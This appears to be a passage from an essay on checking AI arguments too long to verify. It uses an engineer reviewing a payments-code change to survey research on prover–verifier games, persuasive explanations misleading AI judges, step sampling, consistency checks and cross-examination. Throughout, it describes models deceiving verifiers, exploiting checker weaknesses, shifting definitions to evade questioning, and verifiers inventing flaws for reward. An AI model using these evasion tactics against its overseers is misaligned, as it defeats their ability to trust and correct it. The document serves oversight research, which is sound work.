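Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had overstated the tax, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a readable argument. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the solver's reasoning, pressure which they feared could teach a model to hide its intentions.

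To build this version, Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correct answers, then stopped training it. A translator received each of the solver's solutions and had to rewrite it to convince a small verifier while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learned from both, and the rounds continued as before.

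On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method reached only 22.3%. The translations also became shorter and better structured over the rounds.

The advantage is probably smaller than the 22.3% suggests. Kim and Lee's older-style prover had to write its proof without first reasoning in private, which they acknowledge may have been another main cause of its low score. The experiment was also small, using grade-school mathematics and two old models, Llama-2-7B for solving and translating and Qwen2-1.5B for verifying. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The result is good evidence that a translator can preserve a solver's accuracy on short problems, but I would not assume that it carries over to a task as different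 as a 10,000-step argument about payments code.

### What a translation shows about the answer

The engineer can't run one of these games by Friday, but she can ask a second model to rewrite the first one's argument more simply. Every simpler version may have gaps that she or her checker can see. If so, the original answer may still be true and the argument may be impossible to simplify, which would be honest complexity. But the second model may also be too weak, or the answer may be false, so that no sound version exists.

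She can learn which of these is likely by testing the translator on old code changes that the company now knows to be safe or unsafe. If it fails on 10% of the safe changes and 60% of the unsafe ones, a failure on the new change divides the odds that it is safe by six. If the rates are 50% and 60%, a failure is only weak evidence that the change is unsafe. The old changes would need to be about as difficult as the new one, or the translator will look better than it is.

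A fourth possibility is that the translation is fine and the checker is wrong. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that its three best judges sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition problems because the solutions used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. Such judges would wrongly reject an honest model more often when its argument is original. However, roughly 60–65% of their errors were the opposite mistake of accepting a wrong answer.

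Success is also ambiguous, because Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even when that answer is wrong. The translator met this standard 99.8% of the time, so it kept both the solver's accuracy and its mistakes. About 43 of every 100 translated answers were wrong.

The translator may also discard the solver's reasoning and write a new argument for the same answer. For a numerical problem, having to reach the same number at least limits what the argument can be. The payments model's answer is just "safe", so any argument that ends in that word would be faithful to it.

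Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the translator's task in the theoretical version of the game is to trick the verifier. The reward they used in practice only partly corrects this. Among translations of a wrong answer that score above average with the verifier, the more convincing ones earn less, but all of them still earn more than the unconvincing ones. A translator trained this way doesn't intend to deceive, but it could still give the engineer a clear, well-organised argument for a false conclusion.

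*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the translation. A model rewrites a mathematical proof as small modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model can then compare the modules with the original proof and repair any differences. It checks each module separately, assuming the results that module relies on. A further step separates the serious objections from the rest. The process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

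In one example, a proof established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but later steps relied on the stronger claim that all the non-zero members had the same sign. Such an error is much easier to see when the premise and conclusion are side by side than when they are buried in flowing text.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a model that read each proof whole. On 200 AI-written competition proofs, both found around 90% of the faulty steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, it also found considerably more errors. The modular version need not be shorter than the original, but each part is easier to check, so it helps when length is the obstacle, as the payments model claims.

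The comparison with the original matters because checkers often overlook additions. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of models that judge the work of AI agents, one test added an invented sentence to the end of an agent's report. One such sentence claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. A judge that had gone through all six of the agent's steps still passed the report, with a confidence of 0.92.

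A translation is most useful to the engineer when it contains claims she can test. Suppose she reads that a customer can't pay twice because each payment has a unique key and the database rejects duplicate keys. She can check this by finding the rule in the code and sending the same payment twice. If she reads only that the new design handles repeated payments robustly, she has nothing specific to test, however clear the sentence is.

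### When a plausible explanation does harm

Reading an explanation may leave the engineer worse off if she can't test its claims. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 14 AI models that can read both images and text. Each model was given an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

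Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with a step-by-step rationale. With explanations that used 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, they rejected 29.9%, so added rhetoric made no difference on average. Even among wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect, judges accepted between 36% and 39% once an explanation was added.

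The explanations also made the judges less likely to reject right answers. Those rejections fell from 23.3% to 12.6% with a plain justification. Cai and colleagues therefore separated two quantities, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) and the threshold for accepting an answer (c):

d′ = z(R) − z(F) and c = ½[z(R) + z(F)]

R is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, F is the share of right answers that it rejects, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower c means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Plain justifications lowered c by 0.39 on average and step-by-step rationales lowered it by 0.45. d′ showed no clear average change, so the judges could tell right from wrong about as well as before, but they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points,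 so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

On these averages, plain justifications made a judge's acceptance slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right, and its rejection stronger evidence that an answer was wrong. Without explanations, the judges were 1.33 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one; with the justifications, the ratio was 1.24. They were 1.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one without explanations, and about 2.4 times as likely with plain justifications. An answer that a judge rejects despite a good explanation therefore deserves suspicion.

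Cai and colleagues tested whether any added text would have the same effect. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter, so the effect seems to depend on the explanation supporting the particular answer. Explanations had a larger effect on the open-weight models, whose rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation, although Luna showed the usual decline on a second dataset.

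Persuasive explanations led judges to accept more wrong answers even on questions they could usually answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, their rejection of wrong answers fell from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, as did telling them to answer the question before judging, but the results varied a lot. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

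These judges were AI models looking at pictures, and an engineer reading about code may respond differently. She can still easily adapt the second instruction to her own reading. Before she opens the explanation, she can write down how likely she thinks the change is to be safe and which failures worry her most. Then she can check whether the explanation addresses those failures or only reassures her.

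### Recognising a flaw without being able to explain it

Everything so far assumes that someone can state the reason for an answer or the flaw in it. But a model that has learned from experience rather than through steps might recognise a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried to measure this gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique naming the flaw. They then had a model pick the better of two summaries, first by its yes-or-no judgment and then by its critiques, whose validity and severity people rated. If the model picks better summaries by its judgment than by its critiques, it has information that it isn't putting into words.

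Selecting answers by the model's judgment worked better than selecting them by its critiques on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and a reading-comprehension task. On summaries, the gap was about the same in larger models as in smaller ones. A model can show such a gap without concealing anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a particular human writer's style and have learned that this writer makes more mistakes. It would then have reason to expect a flaw without having found one.

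Those models are now very old, but the gap remains. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 newer models to judge 888 AI-written proofs that experts had marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its reasons also had to agree with the experts' account of the errors, the figure fell to 55.1%. The average drop across the models was 12.3 percentage points.

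Part of that drop may be luck. GPT-5.5 also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as an error. A checker that strict will reject some invalid proofs for equally bad reasons. But Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 6% of the valid proofs, and its score still fell about 10 points when its reasons had to be right, so strictness can't explain the whole drop. In the remaining cases, the models may have detected that something was wrong without identifying it, or they may have found only some of the errors.

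The same pattern turns up outside mathematics. The better judge in *trajectory-judge* detected 257 of 300 faults in agents' work but gave the wrong type for 74 of them. Some of these were borderline, because a tool call with an invented product number could reasonably count as either of two types.

Training can make a checker's reasons worse. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a verifier rewarded only for giving a proof the right score can earn full reward while inventing flaws. They added a second model to check whether the flaws were real and whether they justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, rated by the second model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. A checker can therefore reach reliable verdicts for bad reasons, and improving its reasons may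 not make its verdicts more accurate.

An unexplained rejection puts the engineer in much the same position as the original complexity excuse. If her checking model flags the change as probably unsafe without identifying a fault, the warning may reflect a real pattern or only unfamiliar code. She can check how often such warnings have been right on past changes, as she did with the translator's failures. If they have usually been right, she has good reason to delay the change and look harder, even without a specific bug to send back to the model.

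## Checking a sample of the steps

A model that can't explain a whole argument may still be able to explain any part of it. The payments model's excuse is the argument's length, so the engineer can pick some of the 10,000 steps at random and ask the model to justify each one. If the model can't justify a single step in terms she can follow, length was not the only obstacle. If a sampled step is false, the argument fails as it stands, though the change might still be safe for some other reason.

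A sample in which every step holds is harder to interpret. How strongly it supports the answer's conclusion depends on how many steps would have to be false for that conclusion to be false.

### How many steps to check

Suppose that one false step is enough to invalidate the argument, and that exactly one step is false. If the engineer checks 100 steps at random, which takes her an hour and forty minutes, she has a 1% chance of finding the false one. For a 95% chance, she would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000 steps, so sampling would save her only 5% of the work.

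Now suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 1,000 steps are false. If it is false, she has a 99.997% chance of finding at least one false step with the same 100 checks, and a 95% chance with half an hour's work.

| Fewest false steps that could make the conclusion false | Chance that 100 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | about 10% | about 2,600 |
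| 100 | about 64% | about 295 |
| 1,000 | 99.997% | 29 |

How many steps she must check therefore depends more on what share of them must be false for the argument to fail than on the argument's length. If a tenth of the steps in a million-step argument had to be false, 29 checks would give her a 95% chance of finding a false one. If one false step could make a 100-step argument fail, she would need 95 checks for the same chance.

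Arguments in the bottom row usually count or average many things. For example, the model might go through 10,000 old customer complaints, judge that the new code would have prevented 6,000 of them, and conclude that it would have prevented most. That conclusion is false only if at least 1,000 of the judgments are wrong. Arguments that code is safe to deploy are usually in the top row, because a fault in one file can cause customers to be charged twice, no matter how good the other files are. The obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 is also near the top, since nearly every claim in it is true.

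### Adding up passed checks

Zhang and colleagues turn this kind of checking into a rule for accepting or rejecting a claim. The classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that never makes a mistake. Their protocol allows for an honest model that sometimes answers a fair question badly and for a person who sometimes misjudges the answer. It works as follows:

1. Before the review, the checker fixes the claim, the records to check it against, a maximum number of rounds, and δ, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim.
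2. In each round, the checker asks about one part of the claim, the model supplies the details, and the checker tests them.
3. A running evidence value starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by q̄, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would pass that check.
4. The checker accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out.

The limit q̄ takes the checker's own mistakes into account:

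q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly.

For a false claim, the evidence value never rises on average. If q̄ is 0.5, for example, the value doubles at most half the time and otherwise drops to zero. Because it starts at 1, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so a threshold of 100 limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 1%. This holds even if the model adapts each answer to all the checker's earlier questions.

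In the earlier twenty-check example, a false claim passes each check at most half the time and a true claim passes 98% of the time. At these illustrative rates the rule is practical, because seven checks are enough to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1%, and a true claim is still accepted 87% of the time.

Now suppose that a false claim violates only one requirement in 50 and that each check tests one requirement drawn at random. The false claim then passes a check 98% of the time, and the checker needs 228 checks to reach the same 1% level. But the true claim also passes all 228 checks only about 1% of the time. The limit on the false claim's pass rate equals the true claim's pass rate, so the rule can't guarantee that acceptance is any evidence for the claim. Checking each of the 50 requirements once would be much better, because the checks would be certain to include the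 violated one and the true claim would pass them all 36% of the time.

The checker's mistakes do more harm to true claims than to the protection against false ones. In the example with seven checks, suppose the model always answers well but the person carries out only 90% of checks correctly. The number of checks needed then rises from seven to eight, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives falls from 100% to 43%.

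Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which a model proposes a schedule for ten conference sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. Checking this claim means checking 100 requirements. Ten are that each session's speakers and room are available. The other 90 are that no two sessions need the same room or the same speaker at once, which gives two requirements for each of the 45 pairs. An organiser who gets 90% of checks right, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule, needs 332 randomly chosen checks to pass. If only one check in five is random and the rest follow up on whatever looks suspicious, the number rises to 1,663. The follow-up questions may well find more conflicts in practice, but they don't strengthen the 5% guarantee, partly because the model's own answers can influence which ones the organiser asks. Again, it would be simpler to check all 100 requirements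 once.

### Tests with a language model as the checker

The reliability figures in these examples are assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the protocol on people. The nearest evidence comes from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which tested a looser procedure with language models as both prover and verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier, usually a smaller model, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the subclaim that looks weakest. Most of the tests allowed up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

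The table shows the share of the prover's first answers that counted as reliable, separately for true and false answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a broader and harder test, and the researchers used 513 of its questions.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Ratio |
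|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |

The ratio is the factor by which acceptance should change the odds that an answer is true. On GPQA Diamond, acceptance by Haiku was useful evidence. On HLE, it was no evidence or slight evidence against the answer, though that difference could be due to chance. Another pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite, gave too few false answers on GPQA Diamond for a useful ratio.

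Sedoc and colleagues attribute the failure on HLE to a verifier that had too little knowledge of the subject. Such a verifier may challenge only the claims it partly understands and accept the others. An engineer could make the same mistake if she questioned the model only about the parts of the payments system she works on and accepted the rest because the answers sounded confident.

Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception on the GPQA Diamond questions. They gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences. Haiku accepted 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but this difference is small enough to be chance.

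Both figures are lower than the 14.9% of Sonnet's own mistakes that Haiku accepted, but this doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch than honest errors. Sonnet defended a wrong answer to all 198 questions, including many that Haiku could probably have answered itself, while Sonnet's own mistakes were presumably on the hard ones. The test also covered only two ways of deceiving, and a model trained to fool its verifier might succeed much more often.

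None of these results tests the protocol's guarantee, because the verifier challenged whatever looked weak to it instead of sampling at random, and it kept no running total of evidence. It could even accept an answer without asking any questions.

### Making an error show up in many places

A better check can help far more than a longer review. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with matrix multiplication. Suppose a model gives C, a 20-by-20 table of numbers, as the product of two other tables, A and B. If one of the 400 entries in C is wrong, recomputing one entry at random has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the error.

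The checker can instead choose a random column t of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times t. The wrong entry makes the two results differ whenever t has a one in the matching position, which happens half the time. With several wrong entries, the chance of detection is still at least half. A single wrong entry still makes the claim false, but the new check raises the chance of finding it from 1 in 400 to 1 in 2.

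Complexity theorists showed in the 1990s that a similar method works very generally. By the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, anyone can rewrite an explicit mathematical proof so that a few random spot checks will probably expose a false claim, however small the original error was.

But much of the argument about the payments code is not explicit mathematics. One step may depend on whether a customer would take a certain message to mean the payment had failed, and another on whether the company's disputes team would count a late refund as an error. Theorists represent such a step as a question to an oracle, an outside source that gives answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. An oracle can stand for human judgment or a large database.

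*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no efficient proof system works for every computation that consults an oracle. Here "efficient" means that the verifier does much less work than the original computation and, in particular, queries the oracle far less often.

For example, suppose a computation makes 10,000 yes-or-no queries to the oracle and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Changing any one answer changes the result. If the oracle's answers are random, the other 9,999 give no information about the one a deceptive prover changed, so the verifier would have to repeat nearly all the queries, as in the top row of the first table. The method for matrices doesn't help, because no algebraic relation connects the answers.

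### Stable conclusions

The impossibility result rules out a method that works for all such computations, but not one limited to computations that tolerate a few wrong answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a method for these, which it calls robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the prover's answers must be wrong, so checking a small multiple of 1/ε answers at random will probably find an error. The number of checks depends on ε, not on the length of the computation.

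In their simplest protocol for this case, the prover writes out every question and answer and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover then uses standard cryptographic methods to prove that the answers on the list lead to the claimed output. Finally, the verifier picks random positions on the list, has the prover reveal those entries, and asks the oracle the same questions.

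The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing the list later. Without it, a deceptive model could see which steps the verifier picked and then write sound answers for only those. The engineer can get the same protection by having the model write all 10,000 steps to a file and saving her own copy before she draws any random numbers.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses a different protection, which requires the verifier to control the machine that runs the model. The verifier saves the model's state and restores it before each question, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit the others. The engineer could imitate this by asking about each sampled step in a separate copy of the conversation. This approach would not work if the model could keep notes somewhere she doesn't reset, such as a shared file.

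In the main experiment, a simple image classifier guessed which digit a picture showed from six of its pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many of these guesses. Overturning the result typically meant changing about 30% of the votes. A median of 74 to 80 checks was enough to keep the chance of accepting a false result at about one in a trillion, whether there were 256 votes or 67 million.

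The experiment clearly shows that length need not matter, but it was an easy case because the researchers chose pictures with clear majorities. They also point out that a verifier could have estimated the vote without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. On the largest votes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain calculation.

The main question is how many real arguments are stable. Chen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers being right doesn't mean much. This is reasonable for a vote or an average, but many important conclusions do depend on every answer being right. For example, the claim that no customer will be charged twice is meaningful, even though one overlooked case would make it false.

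Chen and colleagues also suggest making tasks stable through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and using the majority answer. This works much better for a single judgment than for a long chain of them. If three people judge each of 10,000 steps, two wrong answers out of 30,000 can change the result of one step and therefore the conclusion. Repetition protects against scattered mistakes, but a deceptive model would put both wrong answers on the same step.

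A chain can also look sounder than it is, because one wrong answer near the beginning may lead to thousands of later questions, all answered correctly. The definition of robustness counts only answers that are wrong for the question asked, so such a chain has a single wrong answer and is not robust.

When a conclusion is stable, the engineer can also tolerate some mistakes in her own checking. Suppose she misjudges 2% of the steps she checks. If she checked 100 steps and rejected an argument at the first apparent fault, she would reject a flawless argument 87% of the time. But if it would take 1,000 false steps to overturn the conclusion, she can allow up to five apparent faults. In an illustrative calculation, she would then accept a flawless argument 98% of the time and an argument with 1,000 false steps only 2% of the time. She couldn't allow five apparent faults in a chain, where any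 one of them might invalidate the conclusion.

If the model's argument is fragile, she can ask for one that is structured differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate procedure also depends on finding a stable argument. Alternatively, the conclusion might rest on a few steps that she can read in full. For example, if the database rejects any second charge with the same key, and every charge passes through it with the right key, then most of the other steps don't matter for double charging. She would check those few claims thoroughly and not sample the rest.

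### True steps and a false conclusion

Sampling finds false steps, but an argument can mislead even when every sampled step is true. William Saunders and others at the research organisation Ought (2020) encountered this problem when they tested whether people could evaluate an argument one step at a time.

In their experiment, an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, not the rest of the case or the review. A claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. The analysis covered 49 claims, with about four steps each in the most detailed version.

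One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. It was supported by two genuine quotations in which the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults, at least one of them a college graduate. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, so the claim was hard to rebut with a short quotation.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Nothing connected the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap. Under one way of combining the judgments, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges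 had not noticed that some key evidence was missing.

The payments code could have the same kind of flaw. Suppose each of two modules never charges a customer more than once. If the first times out after charging and hands the payment to the second, the customer pays twice even though each module charged only once. Sampling more steps about either module would only turn up more true statements. The flaw is in the step that draws a conclusion about the whole system from claims about the two modules, and the engineer should read that step whether or not the random draw picks it. An argument has few such steps near the top. If each conclusion rests on ten others, the top two levels contain only 11 inferences.

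The model also decides what counts as a step. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is false, the model could add 90,000 trivial but true steps, which would cut the chance that 100 random checks find the false one from 1% to 0.1%. It could also put everything doubtful into one broad step that is hard to judge. An honest model might do either just by explaining the easy parts in more detail.

In the tests by Sedoc and colleagues, the prover had this power because it wrote its own subclaims. In the conference example, the organiser writes the list of requirements before the model answers any questions. The engineer can similarly sample from a list that the model can't lengthen, such as the functions in the old code. For each function she draws, she asks where and how the new code does the same job.

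Finally, people often disagree about a step when they see it in isolation. At least four judges rated each step in the film experiment, and their estimates varied widely, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings. With the best settings, which they chose after seeing the data, 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones passed, making a true claim about ten times as likely to pass. With less favourable settings, 12 true claims and 9 false ones passed, making a true claim only about 1.4 times as likely to pass. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of a few steps.

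The engineer can at least measure her own reliability. A colleague could slip ten false steps into her sample without telling her which they are, then count how many she catches. If she catches only five, she should assume that she misses about half of all false steps. Even for a conclusion that would take at least 1,000 false steps to overturn, she would then need 59 checks instead of 29 for a 95% chance of noticing one. Even 59 could be too few, because a deceptive model may disguise its false steps better than her colleague does. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires the checker to stay reliable even when a model gives accurate details in a form that makes her more likely to make mistakes.

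## Looking for contradictions by repeated questions and cross-examination

Checking a sample of steps helps only if the engineer can judge each step. When she can't, she can still compare the model's answers. If two of them contradict each other, at least one is false, and she can often spot the contradiction without understanding the subject.

### Fixed consistency checks

The simplest check is to ask the same question in different words. The engineer could also ask whether the change is unsafe, or ask about something the answer implies. For example, if the change is safe to release to all customers, it must be safe to release to one in a hundred. She can also ask for probabilities, which have to obey the rules of arithmetic. As with sampled steps, she should put each question to a fresh copy of the model that can't see the other answers.

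Suppose one copy of the model gives a 97% chance that no customer will pay twice next month, and another gives an 8% chance that a timeout will make some customer pay twice. Timeouts are only one possible cause of double payment, so if the first figure is right, the second can't be above 3%. At least one of the numbers is wrong, but the engineer can't tell which. The model may be underestimating the overall risk of the change or overestimating the risk from timeouts.

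*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing for contradictions in models that outperform the people who would grade their answers. It began with chess, where superhuman systems already existed. One of them, the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating a board that has no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning, so an engine should rate both versions equally. On 200,000 such positions, Leela's two ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move it had recommended.

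The choice of questions matters when contradictions are this rare. An automated search that altered positions to make Leela's ratings inconsistent found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models on forecasts that nobody could check for accuracy at the time. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong.

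| Check | What must hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A world record for the 100 metres never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

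The last row looks worse partly because of how the researchers scored it. Both sides of Bayes' rule equal the chance that A and B both happen, and the score is the square root of the gap between them. A gap of 0.04 therefore counts as strong, while the negation check requires a gap of 0.2.

Both models are now very old, and newer ones probably contradict themselves less on questions like these. However, a better score on one check may not mean that a model is more consistent overall. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Similarly, training a model on a few known checks might teach it to pass them without making it more consistent elsewhere.

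A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but Fluri and colleagues warn that a model may still be wrong even if it passes simple consistency checks, so finding no contradictions proves very little.

### When an honest model contradicts itself

A contradiction is not a sign of dishonesty. A chess engine has nobody to deceive, so Leela's contradictions were simply mistakes.

Language models can also be inconsistent because they usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Fluri and colleagues measured this by asking identical questions four times. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrasing test, so most of them came from the wording. The engineer can measure this randomness too by repeating a question unchanged before she rewords it.

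Two honest answers can also look contradictory when they are not. In the RSA-2048 example, Honest is sure that one of Dishonest's two claims is false but has no idea which. If a judge asks about them separately, Honest gives each claim a 50% chance of being true. A judge who treated the claims as independent would calculate a 25% chance that both are true, while Honest would put it at zero. Barnes and Christiano handle this by asking how likely the second claim is to be true if the first is. Honest then answers 0%, which removes the apparent contradiction.

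The engineer can use a contradiction to decide where to look, whatever caused it. If two copies of the model give different answers about what happens after a timeout, she can read the timeout code or run it, which is much less work than checking 10,000 steps. If the safety of the change depends on that code, she has good reason to withhold approval until she knows which answer is right.

### Whether deceptive answers change more easily

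If deceptive answers change more often than honest ones, the engineer could treat instability as some evidence of deception. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. The researchers gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user would lose a raise by telling the truth. The model had to recommend either the honest option or the deceptive one. The researchers then reworded the dilemma, regenerated the answer, or added random noise to the model's internal activations.

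In all three tests, deceptive recommendations flipped to honest ones more often than honest ones flipped to deceptive. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of the model's internal space, so a small disturbance is more likely to push the model out of them. To test this, they traced paths between pairs of internal states that led to the same recommendation. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation held along all 192 paths between honest states but only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. In a smaller Qwen model, they found only a slight difference, and only after adding noise.

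Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. When the models answered immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. A recommendation that a model rarely makes is more likely to be a close call, and close calls flip easily whether or not they involve deception. But when the researchers asked for the model's current choice after each sentence of its reasoning, the deceptive stretches were shorter than the honest ones, even where the model finally chose deception. This finding counts somewhat against the simpler explanation.

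These dilemmas also differ greatly from the payments code case, because the models were recommending what a user should do, not defending a false answer against someone trying to expose it. A model that had learned during training to hide flaws might do so very consistently.

Even if deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, that difference could be of little use if deception is rare. Suppose that rewording a question flips 40% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones, and that one answer in a hundred is deceptive. Among 1,000 answers, 4 of the 10 deceptive ones and 99 of the 990 honest ones would flip, so fewer than 4% of the flipped answers would be deceptive.

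Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer may not help either. Yuan and colleagues cut the final decision from a model's reasoning and asked a second model to predict the recommendation. The second model was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only about 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which is close to guessing. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

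### Questioning a saved copy

A model could prepare for the questions in a fixed check. In cross-examination, each question depends on the previous answers, so the questioner can follow up on whatever looks weak. But the model can also predict later questions and adjust its answers.

Suppose the payments model claims that the new code processes every payment exactly once, and concludes that no customer pays twice for an order. When the engineer brings up the double tap, which sends two requests, the model replies that by "payment" it meant a single request. The claim is true in that sense, but the conclusion follows only if "payment" means the whole order. The model can defend both by switching between the two meanings.

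Barnes and Christiano saw this tactic in their debate experiments and proposed a remedy for AI debaters. The procedure saves a copy of the model each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about which part of the argument is under attack. In the payments example, the engineer would reopen the conversation from just after the claim and ask what "payment" means. If the copy answers "an order", the double tap refutes the claim. If it answers "a request", the claim may be true but does not support the conclusion.

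A dishonest model could decide in advance to give the same answer in every copy, but this would commit it to one meaning, and the questioner could then concentrate on the flaw in that version. If it doesn't do this, its copies may give different answers, which the questioner can show to the judge. Guan and colleagues also question restored copies in their rewinding method, but they do so to check sampled answers, whereas Barnes and Christiano do so to settle what a statement meant.

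If the engineer asks only about the word "payment", her question may reveal her line of attack to the copy, so she should ask about several other terms as well. If her software can't reopen an earlier point in a conversation, she could give a new copy of the model the written argument up to the claim and nothing after it. This adapts a method that Barnes and Christiano devised for human debaters, who can't be copied. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the questions on the debater's behalf.

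Saved copies work well against shifting definitions but less well against evasion, because a copy can also answer vaguely. Barnes and Christiano addressed evasion with a separate rule requiring each side to state explicit claims and the next round to take up one specific objection. Without such a rule, a dishonest debater could keep steering the discussion away from the weak parts of its argument.

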